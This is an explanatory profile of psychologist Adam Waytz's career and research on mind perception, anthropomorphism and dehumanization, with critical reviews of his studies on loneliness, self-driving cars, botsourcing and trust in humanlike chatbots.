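# Adam Waytz: his career in social psychology and his work on minds, machines and AI

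## Career, collaborators and honors

Adam Waytz is a social psychologist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, where he holds a chair in ethics. Most of his research concerns the everyday judgment of whether someone or something has a mind. Edge, a website that publishes scientists' essays, describes his subject as the causes and consequences of perceiving mental states in other entities. Those entities have included God, greyhounds, self-driving cars, hospital patients and political enemies.

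Psychologists use the term mind perception for the judgment that another being or thing can think, intend or feel, whether or not it can. A parent who hears a baby cry and concludes that the baby wants company is perceiving a mind. People attribute two kinds of mental capacity, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to plan and act, which a card player attributes to an opponent who seems to be bluffing. Experience is the capacity to feel, which a bystander attributes to a stranger who has just shut a finger in a car door. People can attribute one without the other. For example, most people will say that a bank can plan, but few will say that it can feel pain.

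Anthropomorphism is the attribution of humanlike mental states or traits to something nonhuman, as when an office worker pleads with a jammed printer. Dehumanization, the opposite, is treating or judging a person as if that person lacked a full human mind. A doctor does this, perhaps without noticing, by calling a patient "the hip in room six". Waytz has studied both since graduate school because he thinks a single psychology of mind perception should cover them.

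### From Columbia to Kellogg

According to his February 2024 curriculum vitae (Waytz, 2024), Waytz earned a bachelor's degree in psychology from Columbia University in 2003. He moved to the University of Chicago in 2004, where he earned a master's degree in 2006 and a doctorate in 2009. During his last year there, he taught an undergraduate seminar called Mind Perception. He was a postdoctoral fellow in psychology at Harvard from 2009 to 2011, and a National Institutes of Health fellowship supported him for part of that time. The CV dates the award to 2010–2012. The fellowship's topic, how people imagine their future selves and how that relates to substance abuse, differed from his main research topic.

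Kellogg hired Waytz as an assistant professor in 2011, the year a General Motors grant on autonomous machines began. He became an associate professor with tenure in 2015, then a full professor and the Morris and Alice Kaplan Chair in Ethics and Decision Management in 2020. He has taught ethics and leadership to business students since 2012, and in 2022 he added a course called Leading AI: Organizations, Ethics, and Society.

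Waytz spent 2018–2019 at the Russell Sage Foundation, a New York institution that funds social science. He planned experiments on how automation changes people's views of themselves, others and work (Russell Sage Foundation, *Adam Waytz*). One question was whether fear of losing jobs to machines increases prejudice against immigrants.

The CV also lists a visiting professorship at Bocconi University in Milan for 2024–2025, which was still a plan when he wrote it. An aggregator's profile, me.sh's *Adam Waytz*, has him there from September 2024, but this is weak confirmation. A newer faculty page, Kellogg Insight's *Adam Waytz*, still lists him as Kaplan Professor, with a courtesy appointment in Northwestern's psychology department.

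### Collaborators

At Chicago, Waytz worked with Nicholas Epley, a behavioral scientist at the university's business school, and John Cacioppo, a neuroscientist who studied loneliness. In 2007 they published the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, which explains when people see humanlike minds in nonhuman things, and experiments on loneliness and unpredictability followed. Waytz kept working with Epley after leaving Chicago. In 2017 the two of them and Juliana Schroeder studied a puzzle about charity. In Kellogg Insight's food pantry example, people who would want cash if they were hungry themselves prefer to give a hungry stranger food. The researchers again explained this through mind perception, in this case how people perceive the minds of those who need help.

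At Harvard, Waytz gained two more collaborators, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and Jason Mitchell. Waytz, Wegner, Epley and Kurt Gray wrote a 2010 review of the causes and consequences of mind perception. In a 2012 paper, Waytz, Jamil Zaki and Mitchell reported that the response of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that becomes active when people think about other people's minds, predicted how altruistically a person behaved.

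Gray, a psychologist whose own work centers on mind perception, worked with Waytz mostly on morality, and later on how people assign blame to robots and algorithms. Waytz and Michael Norton of Harvard Business School studied giving human jobs to robots, which they call botsourcing.

Waytz's most frequent collaborator is Liane Young, a moral psychologist at Boston College, who coauthored 19 of the 61 journal articles he lists, compared with 11 for Epley. Waytz and Young's joint work is mostly about how people think about groups, including whether people who see a mind in a group see less of one in its members, and why each side in a conflict attributes its own aggression to love and the enemy's to hate. They bring some of this work together in *Morality for Us versus Them* (Waytz and Young, 2018). They propose that moral thinking about an inner social circle differs in kind from moral thinking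 about outsiders, because people reason about mental states and apply moral principles differently in the two cases.

At Kellogg, Waytz's work with Nour Kteily and Maryam Kouchaki focused again on dehumanization. In 2015, Kteily, Emile Bruneau, Waytz and Sarah Cotterill studied blatant dehumanization, in which people openly rate another group as less evolved. Kellogg Insight reports that people who did so were more likely to support retaliation against that group. In 2018, Kouchaki, Kyle Dobson, Waytz and Kteily studied people who dehumanize themselves and linked feeling less than human to further immoral behavior.

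### Honors

Waytz's best-known honor is the Theoretical Innovation Prize of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He won it in 2008 with Epley and Cacioppo for the three-factor theory, and in 2014 with Gray and Young for a 2012 article, *Mind perception is the essence of morality*. He describes himself as the first person to win it twice. Other profiles date the second prize differently (Newswise lists 2013), but Waytz's CV lists 2014.

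In the 2012 article, Gray, Young and Waytz argued that moral judgment rests on a template of two minds, an agent who acts and a patient who suffers. The more closely an act fits this template, the more wrong it seems. On this account, people blame whatever seems to have agency, the ability to intend harm, and protect whatever seems to have experience, the ability to feel it. The natural objection is that people condemn many acts in which nobody obviously suffers, such as desecrating a flag or breaking a food taboo. The journal printed the article with commentaries from other researchers, and the three wrote a reply. Prizes for theoretical innovation reward new and fertile ideas, so neither award is proof that the theory is right.

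Waytz received the International Social Cognition Network's Early Career Award in 2015, the SAGE Young Scholar Award in 2016, and Northwestern's Walder Award for Research Excellence in 2022. He has also won several teaching prizes, including a 2014 award for a business-school case he wrote with Vasilia Kilibarda about an employee who exposed mortgage fraud at Citibank.

### Whistleblowing, empathy, busyness and money

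That case is part of the research on whistleblowing that Waytz has pursued with Young and James Dungan since 2013. They treat the decision to report a colleague as a conflict between fairness and loyalty, both of which most people consider virtues. Fairness means treating everyone the same, including wrongdoers, while loyalty means protecting one's own group. An accountant who reports a friend's fraud is fair to the customers but disloyal to the friend. On this account, someone who keeps quiet isn't necessarily cowardly or indifferent to right and wrong, and may value loyalty more than fairness. In 2019 the three published a paper on how well moral concerns predict whistleblowing decisions.

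Waytz reached a wider public with two essays for managers in *Harvard Business Review*. *The limits of empathy* (2016) presents empathy as a limited resource, and *Beware a culture of busyness* was the cover story in 2023. He also wrote a companion piece to the empathy essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, telling readers that they cannot feel sorry for everyone.

One of Waytz's findings has failed to replicate. In 2013 Eugene Caruso, Kathleen Vohs, Brittani Baxter and Waytz published *Mere exposure to money increases endorsement of free market systems and social inequality*. They claimed that a subtle reminder of money, such as a faint picture of banknotes behind a page of instructions, makes people friendlier to the existing economic order. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated one of the experiments across 36 samples with more than 6,000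 participants and found no effect. Rohrer, Pashler and Harris (2015), in *Do Subtle Reminders of Money Change People's Political Views?*, also used larger samples than the original and could not reproduce the findings. The 2013 paper should no longer count as evidence that reminders of money have this effect. It was a side project for Waytz, but it came from the same years and field as his early experiments on anthropomorphism, which is a reason to check the sample sizes and replications of those experiments too.

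### The 2019 moral circle study

A figure from one of Waytz's studies became a widely shared political meme. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) examined whether liberals and conservatives draw the boundary of moral concern in different places. A person's moral circle is the set of people and things they think can be treated rightly or wrongly. In the study behind the meme, 131 United States residents (64 liberals, 31 moderates and 36 conservatives) looked at 16 concentric rings, which ran from immediate family at the center through friends, compatriots, all of humanity, mammals, plants and rocks to all things in existence. In one task, participants clicked the ring that marked how far their own circle reached. Big Think's *The story behind the internet’s most viral (and misunderstood) political meme* points out that the instructions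 made the rings inclusive, so anyone who clicked "all mammals" was also including every human being. The heatmaps plot only these clicks. A hot patch near the rim shows where many liberals' concern ends, and their families are well inside that limit. People online have misread the patch as showing where liberals care most, and have concluded that liberals love trees and aliens more than their own children.

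The misreading has spread widely. According to Know Your Meme's *What Does The 'Moral Circles' Heatmap Mean And How Accurate Is It?* (2025), some users were posting the liberal heatmap without context by late 2024, and a photograph of a steak and an avocado, arranged to resemble the two maps, caught on in January 2025. Big Think reports that during the shutdown of the foreign-aid agency USAID that winter, people cited the maps as proof that liberals neglect needs at home. Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*, adds that the Department of Homeland Security used the heatmap for the same purpose. The paper is partly to blame, because its caption says that the maps indicate "highest moral allocation", which is the language of a different task.

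The other task, which does bear on priorities, had participants divide 100 "moral units" among the same 16 categories. This time the categories did not overlap, so giving a unit to mammals left one fewer for family. More conservative participants tended to give a larger share to humans, with a correlation of 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of units forces such tradeoffs, so they ran the task again with 263 new participants and no limit on units. Participants' totals ranged from 10 to 10^53, and the correlation between conservatism and the human share fell to 0.14. Liberals and conservatives did not differ reliably in how much concern they gave in total or to humans.

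The paper's other five studies used much larger samples of visitors to a research website, most of them liberal. Some of the differences were large. Among about 13,000 people, conservatism correlated at 0.46 with the value placed on national security and at −0.41 with universalism, meaning concern for peace and equality everywhere. Conservatives also reported more love for family and less for friends, but both correlations were only 0.065 in size, which Waytz and colleagues call "exceedingly small". Some of the studies asked people which of two sets of moving dots they liked better. Conservatives leaned toward dots that held a tight formation, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.15. Waytz and colleagues take this as a sign that the political difference goes deeper than policy. The evidence is suggestive at best, since they designed the dot studies for another purpose and saw their relevance only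 later.

*Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (Law, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested the meme's claim directly. Young, who had also worked on the original paper, was a coauthor. Participants rated each target separately, so they could express more concern for strangers without expressing less for family. The researchers used a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, four earlier online samples with 3,201 people, and a new preregistered sample of 899. Both liberals and conservatives put those closest to them first, and greater concern for distant targets did not go with less concern for close ones. When participants had only 100 points to divide, liberals gave somewhat more to plants and future generations and slightly less to family and friends than conservatives did, but family and friends still came first. Law told Dolan that ideology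 often accounted for only one to three percent of the variation in concern for distant targets, about the size of the effect that Waytz and colleagues had found in 2019 once they lifted the limit on units.

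## Why people see minds in nonhuman things

In 1757 the philosopher David Hume wrote of "a universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves", which he attributed to ignorance of causes and anxiety about the future. In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz (2013) agrees with Hume about these triggers but not that the tendency is universal. Nearly everyone can perceive a mind in a nonhuman thing, but nobody does it all the time. A driver who thinks nothing of starting the car most mornings may plead with it when it won't start.

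In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphize. The theory does not address whether people are right to do so. Waytz won the first of his two theory prizes for this paper.

### The three factors

The theory starts with what people know, termed elicited agent knowledge. People know from experience what it is like to be human, but not what it is like to be a bat or a thermostat. So when something unfamiliar seems to act, they first reason about it from the human case. Someone who knows how the thing works can correct that first guess. Waytz cites evidence that young children in industrialized cities attribute human capacities to animals before they have learned much biology. Appearance matters too, because eyes or a voice bring a person to mind.

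Two motives then affect how much people rely on this human model. Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, and assuming that a thing has a mind can help with that. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a method in which people treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess program can foresee many of its moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen, without knowing any of its code. People should therefore anthropomorphize more when a thing is erratic or when a lot depends on predicting it.

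Sociality motivation is the desire for social contact and connection. Only something with a mind can be company, so people who lack human company have a reason to see minds in nonhuman things.

A retired man who lives alone might say his laptop "hates deadlines" if it freezes at random and does so on the evening his tax return is due. He knows nothing about failing disks but a great deal about stubborn people, so he explains the freezing as stubbornness. He would hardly think about the laptop if it worked, but when it freezes, this explanation gives him a pattern and perhaps something to try. Nobody has called all week, and a laptop with moods also gives him someone to grumble at. A repair technician with a full house would replace the disk, because she has a better explanation and doesn't need the company.

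All three factors push the retired man in the same direction, so his case, though vivid, is a poor test of the theory. Any of them could explain his behavior, and the theory does not specify how much each one contributes. Useful experiments change one factor and hold the others constant.

### Unpredictable machines

Psychologists had hints about effectance long before 2007. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 30 people an animation of moving shapes, and all but one described it as a human drama. In 2003 Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson had people watch marbles moved by an electromagnet. Those who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as intending anything, but those without control did so significantly more often.

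Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues ran the most thorough tests in *Making sense by making sentient* (2010). They first asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and how much of a mind the computers seemed to have. People who reported more malfunctions attributed more mind to their computers. This is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since someone who already thinks of a laptop as moody may be quicker to notice and remember its failures.

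In three further studies, the researchers varied how predictably gadgets and robots behaved, and each time participants attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. Brain scans also showed that regions people use when thinking about other people's minds were more active when participants considered the unpredictable devices. Epley told Chicago Booth's magazine, in *Are you looking at me*, that seeing a mind in such a thing "may not be mere metaphor". That reading is generous, because a brain region can take part in several kinds of thinking. The scans are good evidence that people used some of the same mental processes they use for each other, but much weaker evidence that anyone believed a gadget had thoughts.

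All three studies also have a rival explanation. People are hard to predict, so an erratic gadget may resemble a person more than a reliable one does. The effect would then come from elicited agent knowledge rather than the wish for control.

Another experiment in the series helps separate effectance motivation from resemblance to a person. Participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of them to predict what it would do. The paid group anthropomorphized the robot more. Both groups judged a robot on video and differed in the incentive, so resemblance to a person cannot easily explain the result. The design does not rule out that the paid group watched more closely, but this is still the best single piece of evidence for effectance motivation.

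Waytz and his coauthors also tested whether anthropomorphizing satisfies the wish for control. They showed people short films of animated shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot, and asked them to write about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively. People felt that they understood and could predict the humanized ones better, but the study did not test whether they actually could. Waytz leaves open whether a player who treats a chess computer as a person is more likely to beat it. He also reports that describing the stock market in human terms can make people expect its current trend to continue, which is a possible drawback of anthropomorphizing.

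### Loneliness and the wish for company

The best-known tests of the theory concern sociality. Epley, Scott Akalis, Waytz and Cacioppo published three of them in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), whose subtitle lists "gadgets, gods, and greyhounds". In the gadget study, which had only 20 participants, people filled in a loneliness questionnaire and rated devices such as Clocky, a wheeled alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper. Lonelier people saw more humanlike traits in the devices.

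In the other two studies, the researchers made people feel lonely. In one, they used a false personality profile to tell some participants that they would probably end up alone. This group then reported more belief in ghosts, angels and God. In the other, some participants watched a film clip about isolation and others watched a frightening one. The isolation clip made people more likely to describe pets with words such as thoughtful and considerate, and to report belief in supernatural agents. The frightening clip did not have the same effect, so a bad mood alone is not enough. The researchers did not claim a large effect on religious belief, writing that disconnection "does not turn atheists into fundamentalists".

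Jennifer Bartz, Kristina Tchalova and Can Fenerci repeated the gadget study in 2016 with 178 people and again found the link with loneliness. This replication matters because the money study that Waytz coauthored failed to replicate. People in the 2016 study who had just thought about a close, supportive relationship anthropomorphized less. But attachment anxiety, a craving for closeness mixed with fear of abandonment, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did.

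Later evidence is mixed. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* reports a survey of 217 adults about their loneliness, social ties and tendency to anthropomorphize. Lonelier adults anthropomorphized somewhat more in the present (a standardized coefficient of 0.21). But people with more social ties scored higher on anthropomorphism overall (0.29), the opposite of what the theory predicts. Much of that second result seems to come from adults' memories of childhood, so it is weak evidence about how social ties affect anthropomorphism in adults.

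The most informative recent test is Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 people finished. On the first day, before anyone knew their assigned task, participants completed a standard loneliness scale and answered three questions about whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. They later rated how much consciousness, agency, experience and human likeness the chatbot or the games had.

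Guingrich and Graziano had predicted in advance that both measures would matter. Loneliness did not: its correlation with anthropomorphism of the chatbot was 0.03. The desire to connect did, with a correlation of 0.40. Among the people playing word games, the same desire had a correlation of only 0.07 with how much mind they saw in the games. (They did see some, perhaps because a puzzle can feel like an opponent.)

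This result fits the 2007 theory better than it fits the popular summary that lonely people humanize machines. In the theory, the cause is the desire to connect, and loneliness is only a proxy for it. As Guingrich and Graziano point out, chronically lonely people may come to distrust others and want less contact. The 2016 attachment result also suggests that the desire to connect matters, since anxiously attached people seek closeness. Still, defending the theory by replacing loneliness with the desire to connect calls for a new test, and this study is an incomplete one. The researchers randomized the daily task but not the desire to connect, and people who want company may also talk to a chatbot differently and so draw warmer replies. The 0.40 figure also comes from only 78 people.

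On average, the three weeks with Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect than the word-game players on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. Users who anthropomorphized Replika more also reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52), and the reports were mostly favorable. People who see a mind in a chatbot evidently believe that it is good for their social lives, but anthropomorphism was not linked to scores on a separate 18-item measure of social health.

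Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tested whether seeing a mind in an AI makes it seem like better company. They recruited 46 people at places such as fairs and a museum. Half read that a Replika character called Jackie had a deep mind and emotion, and half read that it only simulated social functions. Everyone then chatted with Jackie for 15 minutes. Those told that Jackie had a mind rated it 0.42 points higher, on a seven-point scale, as something they could feel in tune with. The description made no difference to whether people thought Jackie could inspire or improve them.

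The two descriptions barely changed how people classified Jackie afterwards, though with 23 people in each group this result is tentative. At the start, participants rated AI in general at 4.24 out of 7 for agency (the capacity to think) but only 2.31 for experience (the capacity to feel). Loneliness again made almost no difference, this time to the link between seeing a mind in AI and finding Jackie companionable. For agency, that link was stronger among people who already felt that their lives had meaning. Banks and Li take this as evidence against the idea that people use AI to make up for missing company, although they measured first impressions and only two of their participants regularly used an AI companion.

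### Overlooking human minds

In *Social Cognition Unbound* (2010), Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo treated anthropomorphism and dehumanization as two ends of one process. They reasoned that the absence of the conditions that lead people to see minds in things should lead them to overlook the minds of other people. Someone who already has plenty of company has less reason to wonder what a stranger is thinking, and so does someone with enough control over others that their thoughts hardly matter.

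Waytz and Epley tested the first of these ideas in four experiments, reported in *Social connection enables dehumanization* (2012). They made some participants feel connected, for instance by having them write about someone close to them. In the first two experiments, these participants attributed less humanlike mental capacity to members of various social groups than the comparison participants did. In the third, the effect appeared mainly in judgments of socially distant people. In the fourth, participants judged detainees described as terrorists, with either a friend or a stranger in the room. Those with a friend dehumanized the detainees more and were more willing to accept harsh treatment of them.

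The finding is uncomfortable because most advice about prejudice treats belonging as a cure. It also fits the 2016 replication, in which thinking about a supportive relationship made people see less mind in gadgets. Satisfying the wish for company seems to make people see less mind in other people as well as in gadgets.

The finding has other possible explanations. Thinking about a loved one sets a high standard, and strangers may seem to have less of a mind by comparison. Having a friend in the room may also sharpen the distinction between "us" and "them". Under either explanation, the effect would be strongest for distant people, as the third experiment found, and neither assumes that connection satisfies a need for company. To choose between the explanations, researchers would have to show that connection lowers interest in strangers' minds even when nobody has a close friend to compare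 them with.

Waytz relies on other people's work for the control side. Deborah Gruenfeld and colleagues found that people in high-power roles were more inclined to treat others as means to an end. Joris Lammers and Diederik Stapel reported that powerful people used fewer distinctively human traits to describe outsiders. Their finding deserves no weight without independent confirmation, because investigators later found that Stapel had fabricated data in dozens of papers.

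### Who anthropomorphizes most

How readily people see minds in nonhuman things depends partly on the situation and partly on the person. To measure the differences between people, Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley published the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) in *Who Sees Human?* (2010). It has 15 scored questions about animals, natural things and technology, such as whether a tree has a mind of its own or the average robot has consciousness. People answer each from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much), so the total runs from 0 to 150. The questionnaire also includes 15 questions about traits that need no mind, such as whether the average camera is lethargic, to identify people who give high numbers to everything.

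People's answers are consistent with one another. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* gives a reliability of 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* gives 0.87. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley also reported that scores predict how much moral care people extend to a nonhuman agent and how much trust and responsibility they place in it. In one of the moral tests, as described by Chicago Booth, people more prone to anthropomorphize were more likely to object to destroying Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, or letting rare flowers be destroyed. Part of that link may arise because people avoid contradicting themselves, since it is hard to tell a researcher that computers have feelings and then say that it is fine to destroy one.

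A deeper objection is that the IDAQ measures considered beliefs, while much anthropomorphism is a quick reaction that people would disown on reflection. An office worker who pleads with a jammed printer may still rate its consciousness at zero, and a philosopher who suspects that all matter is faintly conscious may score very high without ever speaking to a printer. *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* notes that most research in the area relies on explicit reports of this kind. An alternative questionnaire asks about everyday thoughts, such as whether people sometimes wonder if the computer is running slowly on purpose because they shouted at it.

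*Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades* compared the IDAQ with a test of how people see house fronts, which can look like faces. About 300 people in Germany, Canada and Denmark took the test and a nine-question version of the IDAQ. The two sets of scores were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.05. This suggests that "anthropomorphism" covers several habits that need not occur in the same person, and that a single score will miss some of them. It does not invalidate the questionnaire, because seeing a face in a facade is very different from thinking that a house has intentions.

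*“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”* (2026) used the IDAQ to examine whether people prone to anthropomorphize are more open to robots as companions. They were slightly more open, with a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for about 4.3 percent of the variation. IDAQ scores accounted for 6.2 percent of the variation in how alive the robots seemed. They also predicted how much people liked two animal-like robots: Paro, a seal, and Petit Qoobo, a cushion with a tail.

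A care home could therefore learn very little from the questionnaire about which residents would welcome a robot seal. Weak correlations fit Waytz's own account, which attributes much of anthropomorphism to circumstances. More specific questions may predict it better. When Guingrich and Graziano looked for the best predictors of anthropomorphism of Replika, only four of 29 measures were predictive in both of their statistical models. One was the desire to connect, and the other three were general views of AI, including how much agency people thought it had.

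## What happens when machines seem human or take human work

Whether people see a mind in a machine affects how they treat it, including whether they blame it when something goes wrong. Waytz came to this question partly through a prizewinning theory he proposed with Gray and Young in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (2012). The theory holds that people understand morality through a template of an agent and a victim. Because these roles depend on perception, people can see a robot as an agent if they think it can intend, or as a victim if they think it can suffer.

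The theory draws on a large survey in which people rated the minds and moral standing of adults, babies, animals, God and others. Ratings of experience correlated with moral rights, and ratings of agency with responsibility. People therefore think a puppy deserves protection but don't blame it for chewing a shoe. They can get angry at Google, one of the paper's examples of high agency and low experience, without worrying about its feelings. If most machines resemble Google, people will probably blame them more readily than pity them.

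Gray and colleagues also cited cases in which mind perception and morality change together. People with more psychopathic traits saw less capacity for experience in adults, children and animals, and people told to eat beef jerky saw less mind in cows than people who ate cashews. These findings are good evidence that the two are connected, but calling mind perception the "essence" of morality is a much stronger claim.

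Pizarro, Tannenbaum and Uhlmann (2012) disputed the stronger claim in a published commentary, *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*. They think that people mainly want to know whether someone is a good or bad person, and treat acts as clues. In one of their experiments, participants compared two men who had learned that their girlfriends were unfaithful. One man beat his girlfriend, and the other beat his girlfriend's cat. Participants thought that beating the girlfriend was the worse act, but that the man who beat the cat had the worse character. People also condemn someone who bets on a natural disaster, though the bet cannot cause one. Pizarro and colleagues concede that people may care about character because it predicts future harm. Harm would then still matter, but the template of two minds would miss much of what people judge. The disagreement matters for machines because it is far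 from obvious that an algorithm has a character.

### A car named Iris

In 2011–2012, General Motors funded a project called "Effective interaction with Autonomous Agents". Waytz lists himself as a co-principal investigator and gives the amount as $224,143. This grant very probably paid for his self-driving car experiment. The paper's acknowledgments credit a General Motors grant without naming it, and Epley says in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that a grant with the company supported the research. Epley adds that the carmakers' main problem was getting people to use the technology. General Motors therefore had a stake in finding ways to raise trust.

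In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator and randomly assigned each to one of three cars. Some drove a normal car. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The rest had the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice that delivered much the same script. Everyone drove two courses of about six minutes each. On the second, another vehicle pulled out and hit everyone except one person in a normal car. The researchers had designed the crash to be unavoidable.

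After the first course, participants answered eight questions about trust, such as how willing they were to give up control to the car. The researchers reasoned that someone who trusts the car will stay calmer, so they also recorded how much each person's heart rate rose after the crash and had 42 students watch the videos and rate how startled the participants looked.

The table shows each group's average. The mind ratings run from 0 to 10. The other scores are standardized, so zero is about average for the whole sample.

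| Measure | Normal car | Self-driving car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind the car seemed to have | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust, all measures combined | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Trust people reported | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

On the combined measure, people trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car, by 0.48 standard deviations. The clearest difference was in the crash, where people with Iris stayed calmer. The people with Iris did not report significantly more trust, although Waytz and colleagues write in their discussion that this group did. A pleasant voice might calm people without convincing them that the car drives well.

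Waytz and colleagues argue that people trusted Iris more because it seemed to have more of a mind. Their statistical support for this is weaker than it looks. The four questions about mind asked how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Rating a car highly on all of these is close to saying that it drives well, so the answers would probably predict trust anyway.

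The blame score combined six questions about whether the car, its designers and its manufacturer were responsible and deserved punishment. People blamed the normal car least, which makes sense because it did not drive itself. They blamed Iris and its makers 0.44 standard deviations less than the nameless self-driving car and its makers. Epley says in the interview that people blamed Iris less than the other cars, but this is true only of the other self-driving car. Waytz and colleagues attribute the difference between the two self-driving cars to perceived competence, since people are slow to blame a competent driver for a crash that someone else clearly caused. They could not test a crash that the self-driving car caused. People might forgive Iris for that too, or they might be angrier because they had expected more.

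Because the researchers assigned the cars at random, the experiment supports the claim that the name, gender and voice together made people calmer in the simulator and less inclined to blame the car. It cannot show which of the three caused these effects.

### Which jobs people would give to robots

Waytz and Norton (2014) warned newspaper readers in *How to Make Robots Seem Less Creepy* that robots would soon drive taxis, referee sports and assist in health care, and that the public might not be ready for robots in such social jobs. They had tested this in a series of experiments on botsourcing, the use of machines to do jobs that people used to do.

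In *Botsourcing and Outsourcing* (2014), Waytz and Norton first asked 103 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, how comfortable they were with robots taking over their tasks. Average comfort was 3.17 out of 7 for thinking tasks and 2.57 for feeling tasks. When another 266 workers each judged only one kind of task, the averages were 2.39 for thinking and 1.75 for feeling. All four averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so workers were on average uncomfortable with robots taking over either kind of task, though less so with thinking tasks.

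In the next experiment, 54 people read about six jobs, including heart surgeon and accountant. Waytz and Norton kept the jobs the same but varied whether the descriptions stressed thinking or feeling. People were more comfortable with a robot doing a job when the description stressed thinking (4.01) than when it stressed feeling (3.34). This is good evidence that wording alone can change people's attitudes, though the sample was small.

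Waytz and Norton then showed 153 people one robot with wide eyes and a small chin, features that make a face look more emotional, and another with a more mature face. For jobs such as therapist or preschool teacher, 59 percent preferred the emotional-looking robot. With a different pair of robots and 167 new participants, 86 percent preferred the emotional-looking robot for these jobs, while 71 percent chose the less emotional one for jobs such as data analyst. Fifty-seven percent also found the emotional robot creepier, although that result could be due to chance.

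Participants had to pick one of the two robots, so the experiments do not show that robots which seem able to feel make people more willing to replace a therapist. Someone appalled by both could still have counted toward the 86 percent. Waytz and Norton acknowledge that a choice between robots may not capture general attitudes to botsourcing.

They also extended the idea to outsourcing by asking Americans to imagine themselves as chief executives who had to send jobs abroad. Participants rated Chinese citizens as more robotic than Australians (4.05 against 1.74 out of 7) and preferred to send jobs that require feeling to Australia. The same pattern appeared for Germany compared with Spain and England with Ireland. These comparisons are only correlational, since countries differ in many ways besides how robotic their people seem. But they connect botsourcing to Waytz's work on dehumanization,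 because people apparently apply the same stereotype to machines and to foreigners who remind them of machines.

### The dispute over humanlike design

Iris drove no better than the nameless car, so any extra trust in it came from its presentation. Waytz and colleagues consider this useful because even excellent technology does little good if people won't use it. If people are too wary of a safe car, a name and a voice may bring their trust closer to the level its safety justifies. But the same name and voice could also lead people to trust a dangerous car.

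Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* that seeing a mind in an AI system can make people trust it too much and leave them open to manipulation. Epley raised a related worry at the time of the car study, when he told Behavioral Scientist that somebody might one day design a phone that is "the social equivalent of heroin".

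An older test of humanlike framing offers little support to either side. In Roesler (2023), *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, 51 people solved a puzzle with an industrial robot arm. Half read that it was a colleague named Paul, and half that it was a tool with the model name PR-5. General trust did not differ between the groups, and in both it fell after the robot made a mistake, from an average of about 85 to 64 out of 100. But people who worked with "Paul" thought they understood better how the robot worked (3.02 against 2.59 on a four-point scale), although both groups had the same robot and equally little insight into it. This false sense of understanding supports the critics, but the study had fewer participants than planned. The description also did not make the robot seem more human, so the lack of a difference in trust is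 weak evidence about designs that do.

Kadambi and colleagues provide a better test because they varied warmth and competence separately. Their 115 participants had more than 2,000 interactions with a chatbot. For 58 participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show low, medium or high levels of each trait, in every combination. Going from the lowest to the highest competence raised trust by 2.31 points on a seven-point scale, but had no significant effect on how humanlike the chatbot seemed. The same change in warmth raised trust by only 0.60 points, but made the chatbot seem 1.31 points more humanlike.

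The finding that people mostly trusted the chatbot when it was good at its task is only partly reassuring, because most of the effect of competence came from the step between a deliberately poor chatbot and a middling one. Going from medium to high competence added only 0.34 points of trust, less than the 0.54 points from going from low to medium warmth. For chatbots that are already fairly capable, a friendlier manner might therefore increase trust as much as a real improvement would. Warmth also made the chatbot seem 0.40 points more competent, the kind of unearned credit that critics have in mind.

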